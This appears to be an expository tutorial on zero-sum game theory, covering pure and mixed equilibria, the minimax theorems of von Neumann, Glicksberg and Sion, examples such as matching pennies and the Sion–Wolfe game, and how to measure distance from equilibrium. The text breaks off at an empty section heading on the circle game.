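# Pure and mixed equilibria in zero-sum games, and computing mixed equilibria with particles

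## Zero-sum games, pure strategies and mixed strategies

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Examples include chess, two-handed poker and the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) that such a game always has a solution if each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random.

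In the standard set-up, one player picks $x$ from a set $X$ and the other picks $y$ from a set $Y$, each without seeing the other's choice. The x-player then pays the y-player the payoff $f(x,y)$, or receives money if the payoff is negative. So the x-player wants $f$ small and the y-player wants it large. The sets can be small, such as {heads, tails}, or large, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights.

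A single definite choice of $x$ or $y$ is a pure strategy. The x-player's best response to a given $y$ is any $x$ that makes $f(x,y)$ as small as possible, and the y-player's best response to a given $x$ is any $y$ that makes it as large as possible. A pure equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair $(x^*,y^*)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other:

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\; f(x,y^*)\qquad\text{for all }x\in X,\ y\in Y.$$

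The left-hand inequality means that the y-player cannot gain by switching strategies, and the right-hand one means the same for the x-player. The payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game. For $f(x,y)=x^2-y^2$ on the real line, the pair $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium with value 0. Many payoffs have no such pair, and the simplest example has only two strategies per player.

### Matching pennies

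Each player lays down a penny, heads or tails up. If the pennies match, the x-player pays the y-player a dollar; otherwise, the y-player pays the x-player a dollar.

| | y plays Heads | y plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| x plays Heads | 1 | −1 |
| x plays Tails | −1 | 1 |

The x-player would rather have chosen the other side of the coin in every cell that contains 1, and the y-player would in every cell that contains −1. Since one player always wants to switch, the game has no pure equilibrium.

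Now let the players randomise. Say the x-player shows heads with probability $p$ and the y-player with probability $q$, independently. The pennies match with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ and differ with probability $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, so the expected payoff is the difference of the two, which simplifies to

$$F(p,q)=(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If $p=\tfrac12$, the first factor is 0, so the y-player gets 0 on average whatever $q$ is. Likewise, if $q=\tfrac12$, the x-player loses 0 on average whatever $p$ is. When $p=q=\tfrac12$, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the value of the game is 0. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies.

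The argument that no other pair is an equilibrium follows Osborne's *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (2004). If $q>\tfrac12$, the x-player's only best response is to always play tails. The y-player's only best response to that is also to always play tails, so $q=0$, a contradiction. The case $q<\tfrac12$ and the two cases for $p$ lead to contradictions in the same way.

At equilibrium, each player is indifferent between heads and tails. The same kind of indifference holds in every mixed equilibrium, for a reason that *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) sets out as a short lemma for finite games. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of pure strategies it actually uses. If one strategy in the support did worse than some alternative, the player could move its probability to the alternative and do better on average, so the mixture would not be a best response. Every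 strategy in the support must therefore do equally well, and at least as well as any strategy outside it.

Each player's probabilities therefore depend on the *opponent's* payoffs from switching, which can be counterintuitive. Osborne and Rubinstein give a game in which the y-player receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The x-player is indifferent only if the y-player chooses A with probability $a$ such that $2a=1-a$, so $a=\tfrac13$ and the y-player should choose the higher-paying option *less* often. The same calculation shows that the x-player should also choose A with probability $\tfrac13$, and the value is $\tfrac23$. People played differently in the experiments that the same notes report, where 65% of 2,049 people in the y-player's role chose A and 82% of 1,780 people in the x-player's role chose B. Matched at random, those y-players would receive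 about 0.52 a round on average, whereas the equilibrium mixture would have given them an average of about 0.67 against any opponent.

### Averaging makes every payoff linear

Matching pennies has two strategies a side, but the same construction works on any strategy sets. Write $\mu$ for the x-player's distribution over $X$ and $\nu$ for the y-player's distribution over $Y$. The expected payoff is

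$$F(\mu,\nu)=\int_X\!\int_Y f(x,y)\,d\nu(y)\,d\mu(x),$$

which for finite sets is just a sum of payoffs weighted by probabilities. A pure strategy is the special case in which all the probability sits on one point.

Suppose the x-player first flips a biased coin, then uses $\mu_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\mu_2$ otherwise. The expected payoff is the corresponding average of the two:

$$F(\lambda\mu_1+(1-\lambda)\mu_2,\,\nu)=\lambda F(\mu_1,\nu)+(1-\lambda)F(\mu_2,\nu).$$

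The same holds for the y-player, so $F$ is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each distribution when the other is fixed. The calculation only requires that the averages of $f$ be well defined, and a bounded, measurable $f$ is enough. Even if $f$ has many peaks and valleys as a function of $x$ and $y$, $F$ is still bilinear in $\mu$ and $\nu$. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, call this lifting the game to the space of distributions. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the lifted game is an exact infinite-dimensional counterpart of a game with a payoff table, with a linear operator in place of the table.

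Mixed strategies can create an equilibrium in a continuous game that has none in pure strategies. Let both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$. The x-player wants to be close to $y$ and the y-player wants to be far from $x$, so in pure strategies at least one of them always wants to move. Now let the y-player choose 0 or 1 with probability one half each. The x-player's expected payment becomes $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(1-x)^2=(x-\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac14$, which is smallest at $x=\tfrac12$. Against $x=\tfrac12$ the y-player gets $(\tfrac12-y)^2$, which is largest at exactly the two endpoints. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium with value $\tfrac14$, in which only the y-player needs to randomise.

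Wang and Chizat (2022), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, write the general condition in this form. If $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is an equilibrium with value $\rho$, then

$$\int_Y f(x,y)\,d\nu^*(y)\ge\rho\ \text{ for every }x,\qquad \int_X f(x,y)\,d\mu^*(x)\le\rho\ \text{ for every }y,$$

and both hold with equality on the supports (they treat the case of finitely many support points). It is enough to check single points, because an average over a distribution can never be lower than the lowest value it averages over. In the example, $(x-\tfrac12)^2+\tfrac14\ge\tfrac14$, with equality only at the point that the x-player uses.

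Because the expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution, a local equilibrium over distributions is also a global one. If the x-player would gain $d$ by moving all of the probability from $\mu$ to some $\mu'$, then moving 1% of it would gain $d/100$. So a player who cannot gain from any small reshuffling of probability cannot gain from a large one either. This can fail for single strategies, since a point can beat all its neighbours and still lose badly to a distant point. A small reshuffling moves only a little probability, but can send it anywhere in $X$. Linearity gives no such guarantee for sliding the whole distribution a short distance.

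The drawback is that the unknowns are now distributions, which are infinite-dimensional when the strategy sets are continuous. The irregularity of $f$ also remains a difficulty, because finding a best response to $\nu$ still requires minimising $\int f(x,y)\,d\nu(y)$ over $x$, and that function may have many local minima.

### When an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's theorem covers the case where $X$ and $Y$ are finite. It is usually written as

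$$\min_\mu\max_\nu F(\mu,\nu)=\max_\nu\min_\mu F(\mu,\nu).$$

On the left-hand side, the x-player announces a mixture first and the y-player responds; on the right-hand side, the y-player goes first. Going first never helps, so the right-hand side is at most the left-hand side in any game. In matching pennies with pure strategies, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is −1, since whoever goes first loses the dollar. With mixed strategies both are 0, and a player can announce the probabilities, though not the result of the coin toss, without being at a disadvantage. Because the two sides are equal, the value is unique, even if several pairs of strategies achieve it.

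The standard reference for infinite strategy sets is *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952). It proves that a mixed equilibrium exists if both strategy sets are compact (in Euclidean space, this means closed and bounded) and the payoff is continuous. The proof also works for games that are not zero-sum, and goes roughly as follows.

1. Count two distributions as close if they assign nearly the same average to each continuous function. With this notion of closeness the set of all mixed strategies is itself compact.
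2. For each $\nu$, collect the x-player's best responses. There is always at least one, because $F$ is continuous on a compact set. Any mixture of two best responses is another, because $F$ is linear. Do the same for the y-player.
3. This gives a map that sends each pair $(\mu,\nu)$ to a convex set of pairs. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Glicksberg extended to infinite-dimensional spaces for the purpose, yields a pair that lies in its own image. In such a pair each strategy is a best response to the other.

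Nothing in these steps helps anyone compute the pair, and the fixed point comes with no hint of how many pure strategies it uses.

Without compactness, there may be no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. In a game due to Abraham Wald, each player names a positive integer and the higher number wins. Whatever distribution one player picks, the other can name a number large enough to win almost always, so no equilibrium exists. Continuity also matters, but it can be weakened. For compact sets, a value exists if the payoff is only semicontinuous, meaning that its jumps all go in one direction. This is a 1950 result of Glicksberg, which *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria* (2016) restates. According to *Duality Theorems and Vector Measures in Optimal Transportation Theory* (2025), it is also enough for a bounded payoff to be continuous in one player's variable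 alone.

### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game that slips past all of these conditions. Both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff takes just three values:

$$f(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<y \text{ or } x>y+\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } x=y \text{ or } x=y+\tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } y<x<y+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The x-player wants to overbid the y-player, but by less than one half. The y-player can guarantee an average payoff of $\tfrac13$ by choosing 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with equal probability, and no mixture guarantees more. The x-player can hold this payoff to at most $\tfrac37$ by choosing $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with probabilities $\tfrac17$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac47$, and no mixture holds it lower. These bounds differ by $\tfrac{2}{21}$, so the game has no value, and it has no approximate equilibrium when the tolerance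 is small. The difficulty arises near $\tfrac12$, where each player wants to bid just below $\tfrac12$ but closer to it than the other.

Von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value when the game is restricted to a finite grid, but that value can be misleading. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) studies these grid games, with the letters swapped so that its x maximises. On every equally spaced grid with an even number of steps, from four upwards, the value is exactly $\tfrac25$. Repeatedly doubling the number of steps would therefore keep giving $\tfrac25$, although the infinite game has no value. The grid strategies are misleading too, because the x-player's solutions tend to a mixture of $\tfrac12$ and 1, against which the y-player gets $\tfrac35$ by choosing 0. With an odd number of steps, the grid misses the line $x=y+\tfrac12$ and the value becomes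 $\tfrac37$. Three ways of changing the payoff to restore the line give values of $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac25$ and $\tfrac12$, the last of which lies outside the gap.

The lack of a value in this game is fragile. Aspect and Ewerhart show that if the $\tfrac12$ in the payoff is changed to any nearby number, the game has a value again, which is $\tfrac13$ if the number is slightly larger and $\tfrac12$ if it is slightly smaller. But payoffs are discontinuous wherever a bid wins outright or a threshold decides the result, and in those games an answer that stays stable as the grid is refined does not prove that an equilibrium exists.

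### What it means to play a mixed strategy

The obvious reading of a mixed strategy is that the player tosses a coin to avoid being exploited. This makes sense in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, an x-player who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to an opponent who notices, while one who shows heads half the time loses nothing on average against any opponent.

The usual objection to mixed strategies is that if the opponent is already playing the equilibrium mixture, every strategy in the support does equally well, so there is no reason to randomise. Osborne and Rubinstein add that a child playing a finger-guessing version of matching pennies is guessing what the other child will do, or trying to mislead them, rather than randomising. Their point is somewhat persuasive as psychology, but less so as an argument against someone who wants a strategy with a guarantee,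 since the guarantee holds however well the opponent plays.

A mixed strategy can also describe a large population in which each member always plays the same pure strategy. There is one population of x-players and another of y-players, and one player is drawn from each whenever the game takes place. If half of each population always shows heads and the other half tails, every player faces even odds and has no reason to change. Osborne shows that this is equivalent to individual randomising, because an action has the same probability in each play whether a fraction $p$ of the population always chooses it or every member chooses it with probability $p$. Course slides from Bocconi University (2026) present this as the preferred interpretation, with the mixed equilibrium as a stationary state of a population. It is also convenient for computation, because a computer can store a population as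 a list of pure strategies with weights.

The third reading, known as purification, takes the probabilities to describe what a player's opponent doesn't know. It comes from Harsanyi (1973), *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, which supposes that each player has small private preferences that the payoff table leaves out. In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player gets a bonus for showing heads, drawn at random between 0 and 10 cents, which the opponent cannot see. (The game is then no longer quite zero-sum.) There is an equilibrium in which the y-player shows heads whenever the bonus exceeds about 4.9 cents, and the x-player whenever it exceeds about 5.1 cents. Neither player randomizes, and each is almost never indifferent, but an observer who can't see the bonuses would find the y-player showing heads about 51.3% of the time and the x-player about 48.8%. Both figures tend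 to 50% as the bonuses shrink to zero. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games every mixed equilibrium arises as such a limit, provided that the private disturbances to the payoffs are independent.

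## Checking whether a game has a pure equilibrium

If the x-player commits to a single strategy $x$ and the y-player replies after seeing it, the x-player's loss is $\max_y f(x,y)$. The smallest loss the x-player can guarantee is therefore the pure min-max, $\min_x\max_y f(x,y)$. If the y-player commits first, the most that player can secure is the pure max-min, $\max_y\min_x f(x,y)$. Going first never helps, so the max-min is at most the min-max. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the two values are equal, some $x$ attains the min-max, and some $y$ attains the max-min.

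The proof takes a few lines. If $(x^*,y^*)$ is a pure equilibrium, then

$$\min_x\max_y f\;\le\;\max_y f(x^*,y)\;=\;f(x^*,y^*)\;=\;\min_x f(x,y^*)\;\le\;\max_y\min_x f,$$

and since the max-min cannot exceed the min-max, everything in this line is equal. Conversely, let $x^*$ attain the min-max and $y^*$ the max-min, and let both numbers equal $v$. Then $f(x^*,y)\le v$ for every $y$ and $f(x,y^*)\ge v$ for every $x$. Together these force $f(x^*,y^*)=v$, and the two inequalities become the definition of a pure equilibrium. Any $x$ that attains the min-max therefore goes with any $y$ that attains the max-min.

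A continuous payoff on compact sets always attains both numbers. This can fail without compactness. If $f(x,y)=e^x$ and $x$ ranges over the whole real line, both numbers are 0, but no $x$ attains them because moving further left always lowers the payoff.

In a payoff table where $x$ picks the row, a pure equilibrium is a cell that is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column. For other games, ruling out a pure equilibrium is often much easier than finding one. If the y-player can answer every $x$ with a $y$ that makes the payoff at least $a$, the min-max is at least $a$. If the x-player can answer every $y$ with an $x$ that keeps the payoff at or below $b$, the max-min is at most $b$. If $a>b$, there is no pure equilibrium. These replies don't have to be the best ones. In matching pennies, the y-player can copy the other coin and the x-player can show the opposite side, which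 gives $a=1$ and $b=-1$, the values found earlier.

### Payoffs that are convex in x and concave in y

A pure equilibrium exists if the payoff $f$ is continuous, convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and both strategy sets are compact and convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its points. The payoff is convex in $x$ if, for each fixed $y$, the payoff at a weighted average of strategies is at most the same weighted average of their payoffs. It is concave in $y$ if, for each fixed $x$, the payoff at a weighted average of strategies is at least that average of their payoffs.

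The quickest explanation starts from a mixed equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ with value $v$, which Glicksberg's theorem supplies. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the means of the two distributions. They are legitimate strategies because the sets are convex. Then

$$f(\bar x,y)\le\int f(x,y)\,d\mu^*(x)\le v\ \text{ for all }y,\qquad f(x,\bar y)\ge\int f(x,y)\,d\nu^*(y)\ge v\ \text{ for all }x.$$

In each chain, the first inequality follows from convexity or concavity and the second from the equilibrium property. So $(\bar x,\bar y)$ is a pure equilibrium with the same value, and these players gain nothing by randomising instead of playing the mean. If the convexity or concavity is strict, randomising is worse than playing the mean, which is why every equilibrium is pure in the games that *Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) analyses.

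The two halves of the argument are independent. If $f$ is convex in $x$ but not concave in $y$, the x-player still has a single strategy $\bar x$ that keeps the payoff at or below $v$, so the pure min-max equals the value of the mixed game and only the y-player may need to randomise.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that a weaker condition is enough. The payoff need only be quasi-convex in $x$, meaning that for each $y$ and each number $c$ the strategies with $f(x,y)\le c$ form a convex set, and quasi-concave in $y$, meaning that $-f$ is quasi-convex in $y$. In one dimension, a quasi-convex payoff cannot rise and then fall, but it need not be convex, as $\sqrt{|x|}$ shows. Averaging no longer works here, because replacing a mixed strategy with its mean can raise the payoff that the $x$-player is minimizing. Under $\sqrt{|x|}$, an even mixture of 0 and 1 has expected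 payoff $\tfrac12$, while the payoff at the mean is about 0.71.

Sion argued by contradiction instead. Suppose some number $c$ lies strictly between the max-min and the min-max.

1. Every $x$ then has a reply that pushes the payoff above $c$, and every $y$ has one that pushes it below $c$. By compactness, finitely many replies on each side are enough.
2. Sion thins the two finite sets in turn until he can remove nothing more. A covering lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz then gives a point $y_0$, an average of the remaining y-strategies, for which $f(x,y_0)<c$ at every remaining x-strategy. Quasi-convexity extends this to all averages of them.
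3. The same reasoning with the players exchanged gives an average $x_0$ of the remaining x-strategies for which $f(x_0,y)>c$ at all averages of the remaining y-strategies. So $f(x_0,y_0)$ is both below and above $c$, which is impossible.

Sion's theorem allows the payoff to jump as long as it is lower semicontinuous in $x$ and upper semicontinuous in $y$. Under this condition, if a player's strategies approach a limit, the limit does at least as well against any fixed opponent strategy. Sion also showed that this requirement can hardly be relaxed. In his counterexample, both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the x-player's loss is 0 if $x=0$ and $y<\tfrac12$, or if $x=1$ and $y\ge\tfrac12$, and 1 otherwise. The payoff is quasi-convex in $x$ and quasi-concave in $y$, yet the min-max is 1 and the max-min is 0. The game is much like matching pennies, except that the x-player tries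 to guess which half of the interval contains $y$ instead of which side of a coin the opponent chose.

### Two games on intervals

Suppose $f(x,y)=xy$ and both players choose from $[-1,1]$. The payoff is linear in each variable, so it is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. The maximum over $y$ is $\max_y xy=|x|$, which is smallest at $x=0$, and the minimum over $x$ is $\min_x xy=-|y|$, which is largest at $y=0$. Both values are 0, so the origin is the only pure equilibrium, although simple gradient steps fail to reach it. This game is matching pennies with mixed strategies. If the players choose heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, substituting $x=2p-1$ and $y=2q-1$ turns the expected payoff $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ into $xy$, and the origin corresponds to two fair coins. Von Neumann's theorem follows from Sion's in the same way, because mixing turns any payoff table into a bilinear payoff on compact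 convex sets.

The game $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$ on $[0,1]$ has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses it as a trivial example of a problem with no pure solution. The x-player can always copy $y$, so the max-min is 0. The y-player's best reply to $x$ is the farther endpoint, so the min-max is $\tfrac14$, at $x=\tfrac12$. Since the two values differ, there is no pure equilibrium. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) points out that the game has no pure local equilibrium either. If $x\neq y$, the x-player gains by a small step towards $y$, and if $x=y$, the y-player gains by a small step away.

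The payoff is convex in $x$, so the x-player has no need to randomise, and that makes the mixed equilibrium easy to derive. If $\nu$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the x-player's expected cost is

$$\int (x-y)^2\,d\nu(y)=(x-m)^2+s^2,$$

and the only best response is $x=m$. The y-player in turn uses only points as far as possible from $m$. If $m<\tfrac12$, the only such point is 1, which would make the mean 1, a contradiction, and $m>\tfrac12$ fails in the same way. So $m=\tfrac12$, the y-player uses both endpoints, and the mean is $\tfrac12$ only if they are equally likely. This recovers the equilibrium that the general conditions confirmed earlier, and it also shows that there is no other. Its value equals the pure min-max, as convexity in $x$ requires.

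### A game on a circle

The third game is one that Wang and Chizat built to test their algorithm, and it is small enough to work out by hand. Each player picks a point on a circle of circumference 1, so that 0 and 1 are the same point, and the payoff is

$$f(x,y)=2\cos\big(2\pi(x+y)\big)+\sin(4\pi x)+\sin(4\pi y).$$

The sine in $x$ is lowest at $x=\tfrac38$ and $x=\tfrac78$, and the sine in $y$ is highest at $y=\tfrac18$ and $y=\tfrac58$. The cosine depends on both players' choices. The x-player wants $x+y$ to be half a turn, and the y-player wants it to be a whole turn.

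If the y-player answers every $x$ with $y=-x$, the two sines cancel and the payoff is 2. If the x-player answers every $y$ with $x=\tfrac12-y$, the sines cancel again and the payoff is −2. The pure min-max is therefore at least 2 and the pure max-min is at most −2, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

These bounds are exact. At $x=\tfrac38$ the payoff is $2c^2+2c-2$ with $c=\cos(2\pi y+\tfrac{3\pi}{4})$, and it never exceeds 2. At $y=\tfrac18$ it is $2+2c-2c^2$ with $c=\cos(2\pi x+\tfrac{\pi}{4})$, and it never falls below −2. The payoffs on the four points that the sine terms favour are:

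| | y = 5/8 | y = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3/8 | 2 | −2 |
| x = 7/8 | −2 | 2 |

This is the matching pennies table with the payoffs doubled. Wang and Chizat prove that the game's only mixed equilibrium is the one the table suggests, in which each player chooses between two points with equal probability and the value is 0. This is halfway between the two pure values, so each player does better by 2 when randomising than when openly committing to a single point.

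If we replace the coefficient 2 with any positive number $k$, the same replies give $k$ and $-k$, so even a tiny coupling rules out a pure equilibrium. With $k=0$, each player solves a separate problem and $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$ is a pure equilibrium, though the payoff is just as far from convex. So Sion's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A computer can also run the test by evaluating $f$ on a grid, without any clever replies. Let $\delta$ be the most that the payoff can change when either player's strategy moves to the nearest grid point. The grid's min-max and max-min are each within $\delta$ of the true ones, so a gap larger than $2\delta$ between them proves that no pure equilibrium exists. In the circle game, the slope in either variable is at most $8\pi$. With eight equally spaced points per player, $2\delta$ is at most $\pi$ and the grid's gap is 4, so 64 evaluations prove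 that the game has no pure equilibrium. A gap of $2\delta$ or less is inconclusive, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the strategy sets.

### Why nonconvex payoffs usually fail the test

A pure equilibrium is a point where the two players' best-response curves cross. When $f$ is continuous, convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, each set of best responses is convex and moves without jumping, so the curves have to cross. If the payoff has several valleys, the best response can jump from one valley to another, and the other player's curve can pass through the gap, leaving no pure equilibrium.

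The circle game has such a jump. As $y$ increases from $-\tfrac18$ to $\tfrac38$, the x-player's best response falls slowly from $\tfrac{11}{24}$ to $\tfrac{7}{24}$. At $y=\tfrac38$ two responses tie for best, and beyond it the best response is near $\tfrac{23}{24}$, on the other side of the circle. The y-player's best response to any $x$ between $\tfrac{7}{24}$ and $\tfrac{11}{24}$ lies between about 0.60 and 0.65, which is past the jump. If the players took turns playing best responses, they would soon cycle through $x=\tfrac38$, $y=\tfrac58$, $x=\tfrac78$, $y=\tfrac18$.

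How often this happens depends on how many separate strategies compete. For a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns filled at random, *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives the probability of a pure equilibrium as

$$\frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n-1)!}.$$

The formula comes from counting orderings when there are no ties. A cell is an equilibrium if the $n-1$ others in its row are all smaller and the $m-1$ others in its column are all larger. Of the $(m+n-1)!$ equally likely orderings of the cell and these others, $(m-1)!\,(n-1)!$ meet this condition. At most one of the $mn$ cells can be an equilibrium, so their probabilities add. The total is $\tfrac23$ for a 2×2 table, 0.3 for 3×3 and about 1 in 9,200 for 10×10. For large square tables, each additional strategy per player divides the probability by about four, consistent with the exponential decay that *Matrix Games, Mixed Strategies, and Statistical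 Mechanics* reports.

When payoffs are smooth, neighbouring strategies earn similar amounts, so the numbers for random tables don't apply directly. A rough way to adapt them is to count valleys and peaks instead of strategies. By this estimate, a payoff with two valleys and two peaks might well have a pure equilibrium, while one with dozens of each almost certainly does not, unless its structure, such as a weak coupling between the players, makes one more likely.

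Deciding the question for a particular payoff in many dimensions can be very hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, so no algorithm answers it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. This remains true if the players ignore gains smaller than $\tfrac{1}{384}$. Their proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, where each clause contains at most three variables and each variable appears in at most three clauses. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a standard NP-hard problem. They turn the formula into the payoff

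$$f=\sum_j P_j(x)\,(w_j-z_j)^2,$$

in which the minimising player controls $x$ and $w$, the maximising player controls $z$, and all variables lie between 0 and 1. The factor $P_j(x)$ is 0 when $x$ satisfies clause $j$.

If some $x$ satisfies the whole formula, the payoff is 0 whatever the maximising player does, so the game has a pure equilibrium. Conversely, the terms contain copies of the game $(x-y)^2$, in which one player can always gain, so an approximate equilibrium can exist only if every $P_j(x)$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{24}$. In that case, setting each variable to true with probability $x_i$ leaves each clause unsatisfied with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{24}$. Each clause shares variables with at most six others, so the Lovász local lemma, a result about events that are mostly independent, implies that some assignment satisfies them all. An approximate pure equilibrium therefore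 exists exactly when the formula has a solution. This is a worst-case result about payoffs built to be hard, and the reply rules above may still settle a given game in a line or two.

### How many strategies a mixed equilibrium uses

Someone who has ruled out a pure equilibrium will want to know how complicated the mixed one has to be. The circle game needs two points per player. In general the answer depends on how the two players' strategies enter the payoff together. A game is separable if its payoff is a finite sum of products,

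$$f(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{n}c_{kl}\,g_k(x)\,h_l(y),$$

with continuous $g_k$ and $h_l$. Polynomials qualify, and so do finite sums of sines and cosines. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2007), in *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games*, proved that on compact sets such a game always has an equilibrium in which the x-player uses at most $m+1$ strategies and the y-player at most $n+1$. They proved this for games that are not zero-sum as well.

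The expected payoff depends on $\mu$ only through the averages of $g_1,\dots,g_m$. These $m$ averages form a point in $m$-dimensional space, which is an average of the points $(g_1(x),\dots,g_m(x))$. By Carathéodory's theorem, some weighted average of at most $m+1$ of these points equals the same point. The x-player can therefore replace $\mu$ with a mixture of at most $m+1$ strategies without changing the expected payoff against any opponent, so an equilibrium remains an equilibrium after the replacement.

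Stein and colleagues sharpen the bound by counting only the averages that can affect the other player. For one game with cubic payoffs, the first count gives at most five strategies for each player and the sharper one gives two for one player and four for the other. In the circle game,

$$2\cos(2\pi x+2\pi y)=2\cos(2\pi x)\cos(2\pi y)-2\sin(2\pi x)\sin(2\pi y),$$

so only the averages of $\cos(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(2\pi x)$ matter to the y-player's choice. The term $\sin(4\pi x)$ shifts all of the y-player's payoffs by the same amount and can be left out of the count. Each player then needs at most three points, and the equilibrium uses two. In $(x-y)^2=x^2-2xy+y^2$ the only coupling is $-2xy$, so the bound is two points per player, and the y-player uses both.

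Tables without any such structure need mixtures over far more actions. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (Zhou, 2026) studies $n\times n$ games whose entries are independent draws from one symmetric distribution with finite variance. For large $n$, each player's equilibrium strategy uses about half of the $n$ actions, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/8}$. With 100 actions, that is about 50 actions with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The weights are uneven, and the sum of their squares is the same as for an even mixture over about 32 actions.

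Continuous games that are not separable are not guaranteed to have a finite equilibrium. Stein and colleagues showed that their counting argument cannot extend to any of these games, though some may still have a finite equilibrium. The standard example of a game without one is due to Oliver Gross, and its payoff is a ratio of polynomials. Its only equilibrium has both players using the Cantor distribution, which splits the probability equally between the outer thirds of an interval, does the same within each of those thirds, and continues forever. No single point has positive probability, yet the distribution has no density either. Kosohorská and colleagues tested a game of this kind using an algorithm that searches for points where neither player can improve by following their gradient. It stopped within 84 milliseconds at $(0,\,0.497)$, which is not even a local equilibrium.

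If the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact, finite mixtures can come arbitrarily close to equilibrium. For any $\delta > 0$, there is a finite grid so fine that moving either player's strategy to the nearest grid point changes the payoff by at most $\delta$. The game restricted to this grid has a mixed equilibrium by von Neumann's theorem, and in the full game neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by deviating from it.

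## Measuring how far a candidate is from equilibrium

An algorithm that looks for a mixed equilibrium returns a pair $(\mu,\nu)$ that is rarely exactly right, and usually nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. The standard measure of error needs only the payoff. Let the y-player find the best reply to $\mu$, let the x-player find the best reply to $\nu$, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{NI}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{y}\int f(x,y)\,d\mu(x)\;-\;\min_{x}\int f(x,y)\,d\nu(y).$$

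This is the Nikaido-Isoda error, also called the duality gap or NashConv. It comes from a function that Nikaido and Isoda introduced in 1955 for games with any number of players (Marrinan, Shanbhag and Yousefian, 2025, *On the Sampling-based Computation of Nash Equilibria under Uncertainty*). "Exploitability" means half of this error in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) but the whole error in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026), so it is worth checking the definition before comparing published figures.

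The maximum and minimum run over single strategies, even though the candidates are distributions, because a mixed reply never does better than the best pure strategy in its support. Computing the error therefore takes one maximisation over $y$ and one minimisation over $x$.

To see why the error is never negative, write $F(\mu,y)$ for the expected payoff when the y-player always plays $y$, and $F(x,\nu)$ likewise. Adding and subtracting the current payoff gives

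$$\mathrm{NI}(\mu,\nu)=\Big[\max_y F(\mu,y)-F(\mu,\nu)\Big]+\Big[F(\mu,\nu)-\min_x F(x,\nu)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the most that the y-player can gain by switching while the opponent's mixture stays fixed, and the second is the same for the x-player. Neither is negative, because the best pure reply does at least as well as the current mixture. The sum is zero exactly when neither player can gain, which is the definition of an equilibrium. If both players switched at once, their actual gains would cancel, because the game is zero-sum.

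### What an error of ε guarantees

If the error is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes this for payoff tables, and it holds for the same reason in any zero-sum game. Conversely, if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the error can still be as large as $2\varepsilon$.

There is also a guarantee against opponents who do something else entirely. The value $v$ is the lowest ceiling that the x-player can put on the expected payoff and the highest floor that the y-player can put under it, so

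$$\min_x F(x,\nu)\;\le\; v\;\le\;\max_y F(\mu,y).$$

The error is the difference between the two outer numbers, so they differ by at most $\varepsilon$. An x-player who uses $\mu$ therefore pays at most $v+\varepsilon$ on average against anyone, and a y-player who uses $\nu$ receives at least $v-\varepsilon$. The midpoint of the two numbers is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the value $v$. We can also take $\mu$ from one run of an algorithm and $\nu$ from another, because the error of the new pair is at most the sum of the errors of the two runs.

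### The error in the circle game

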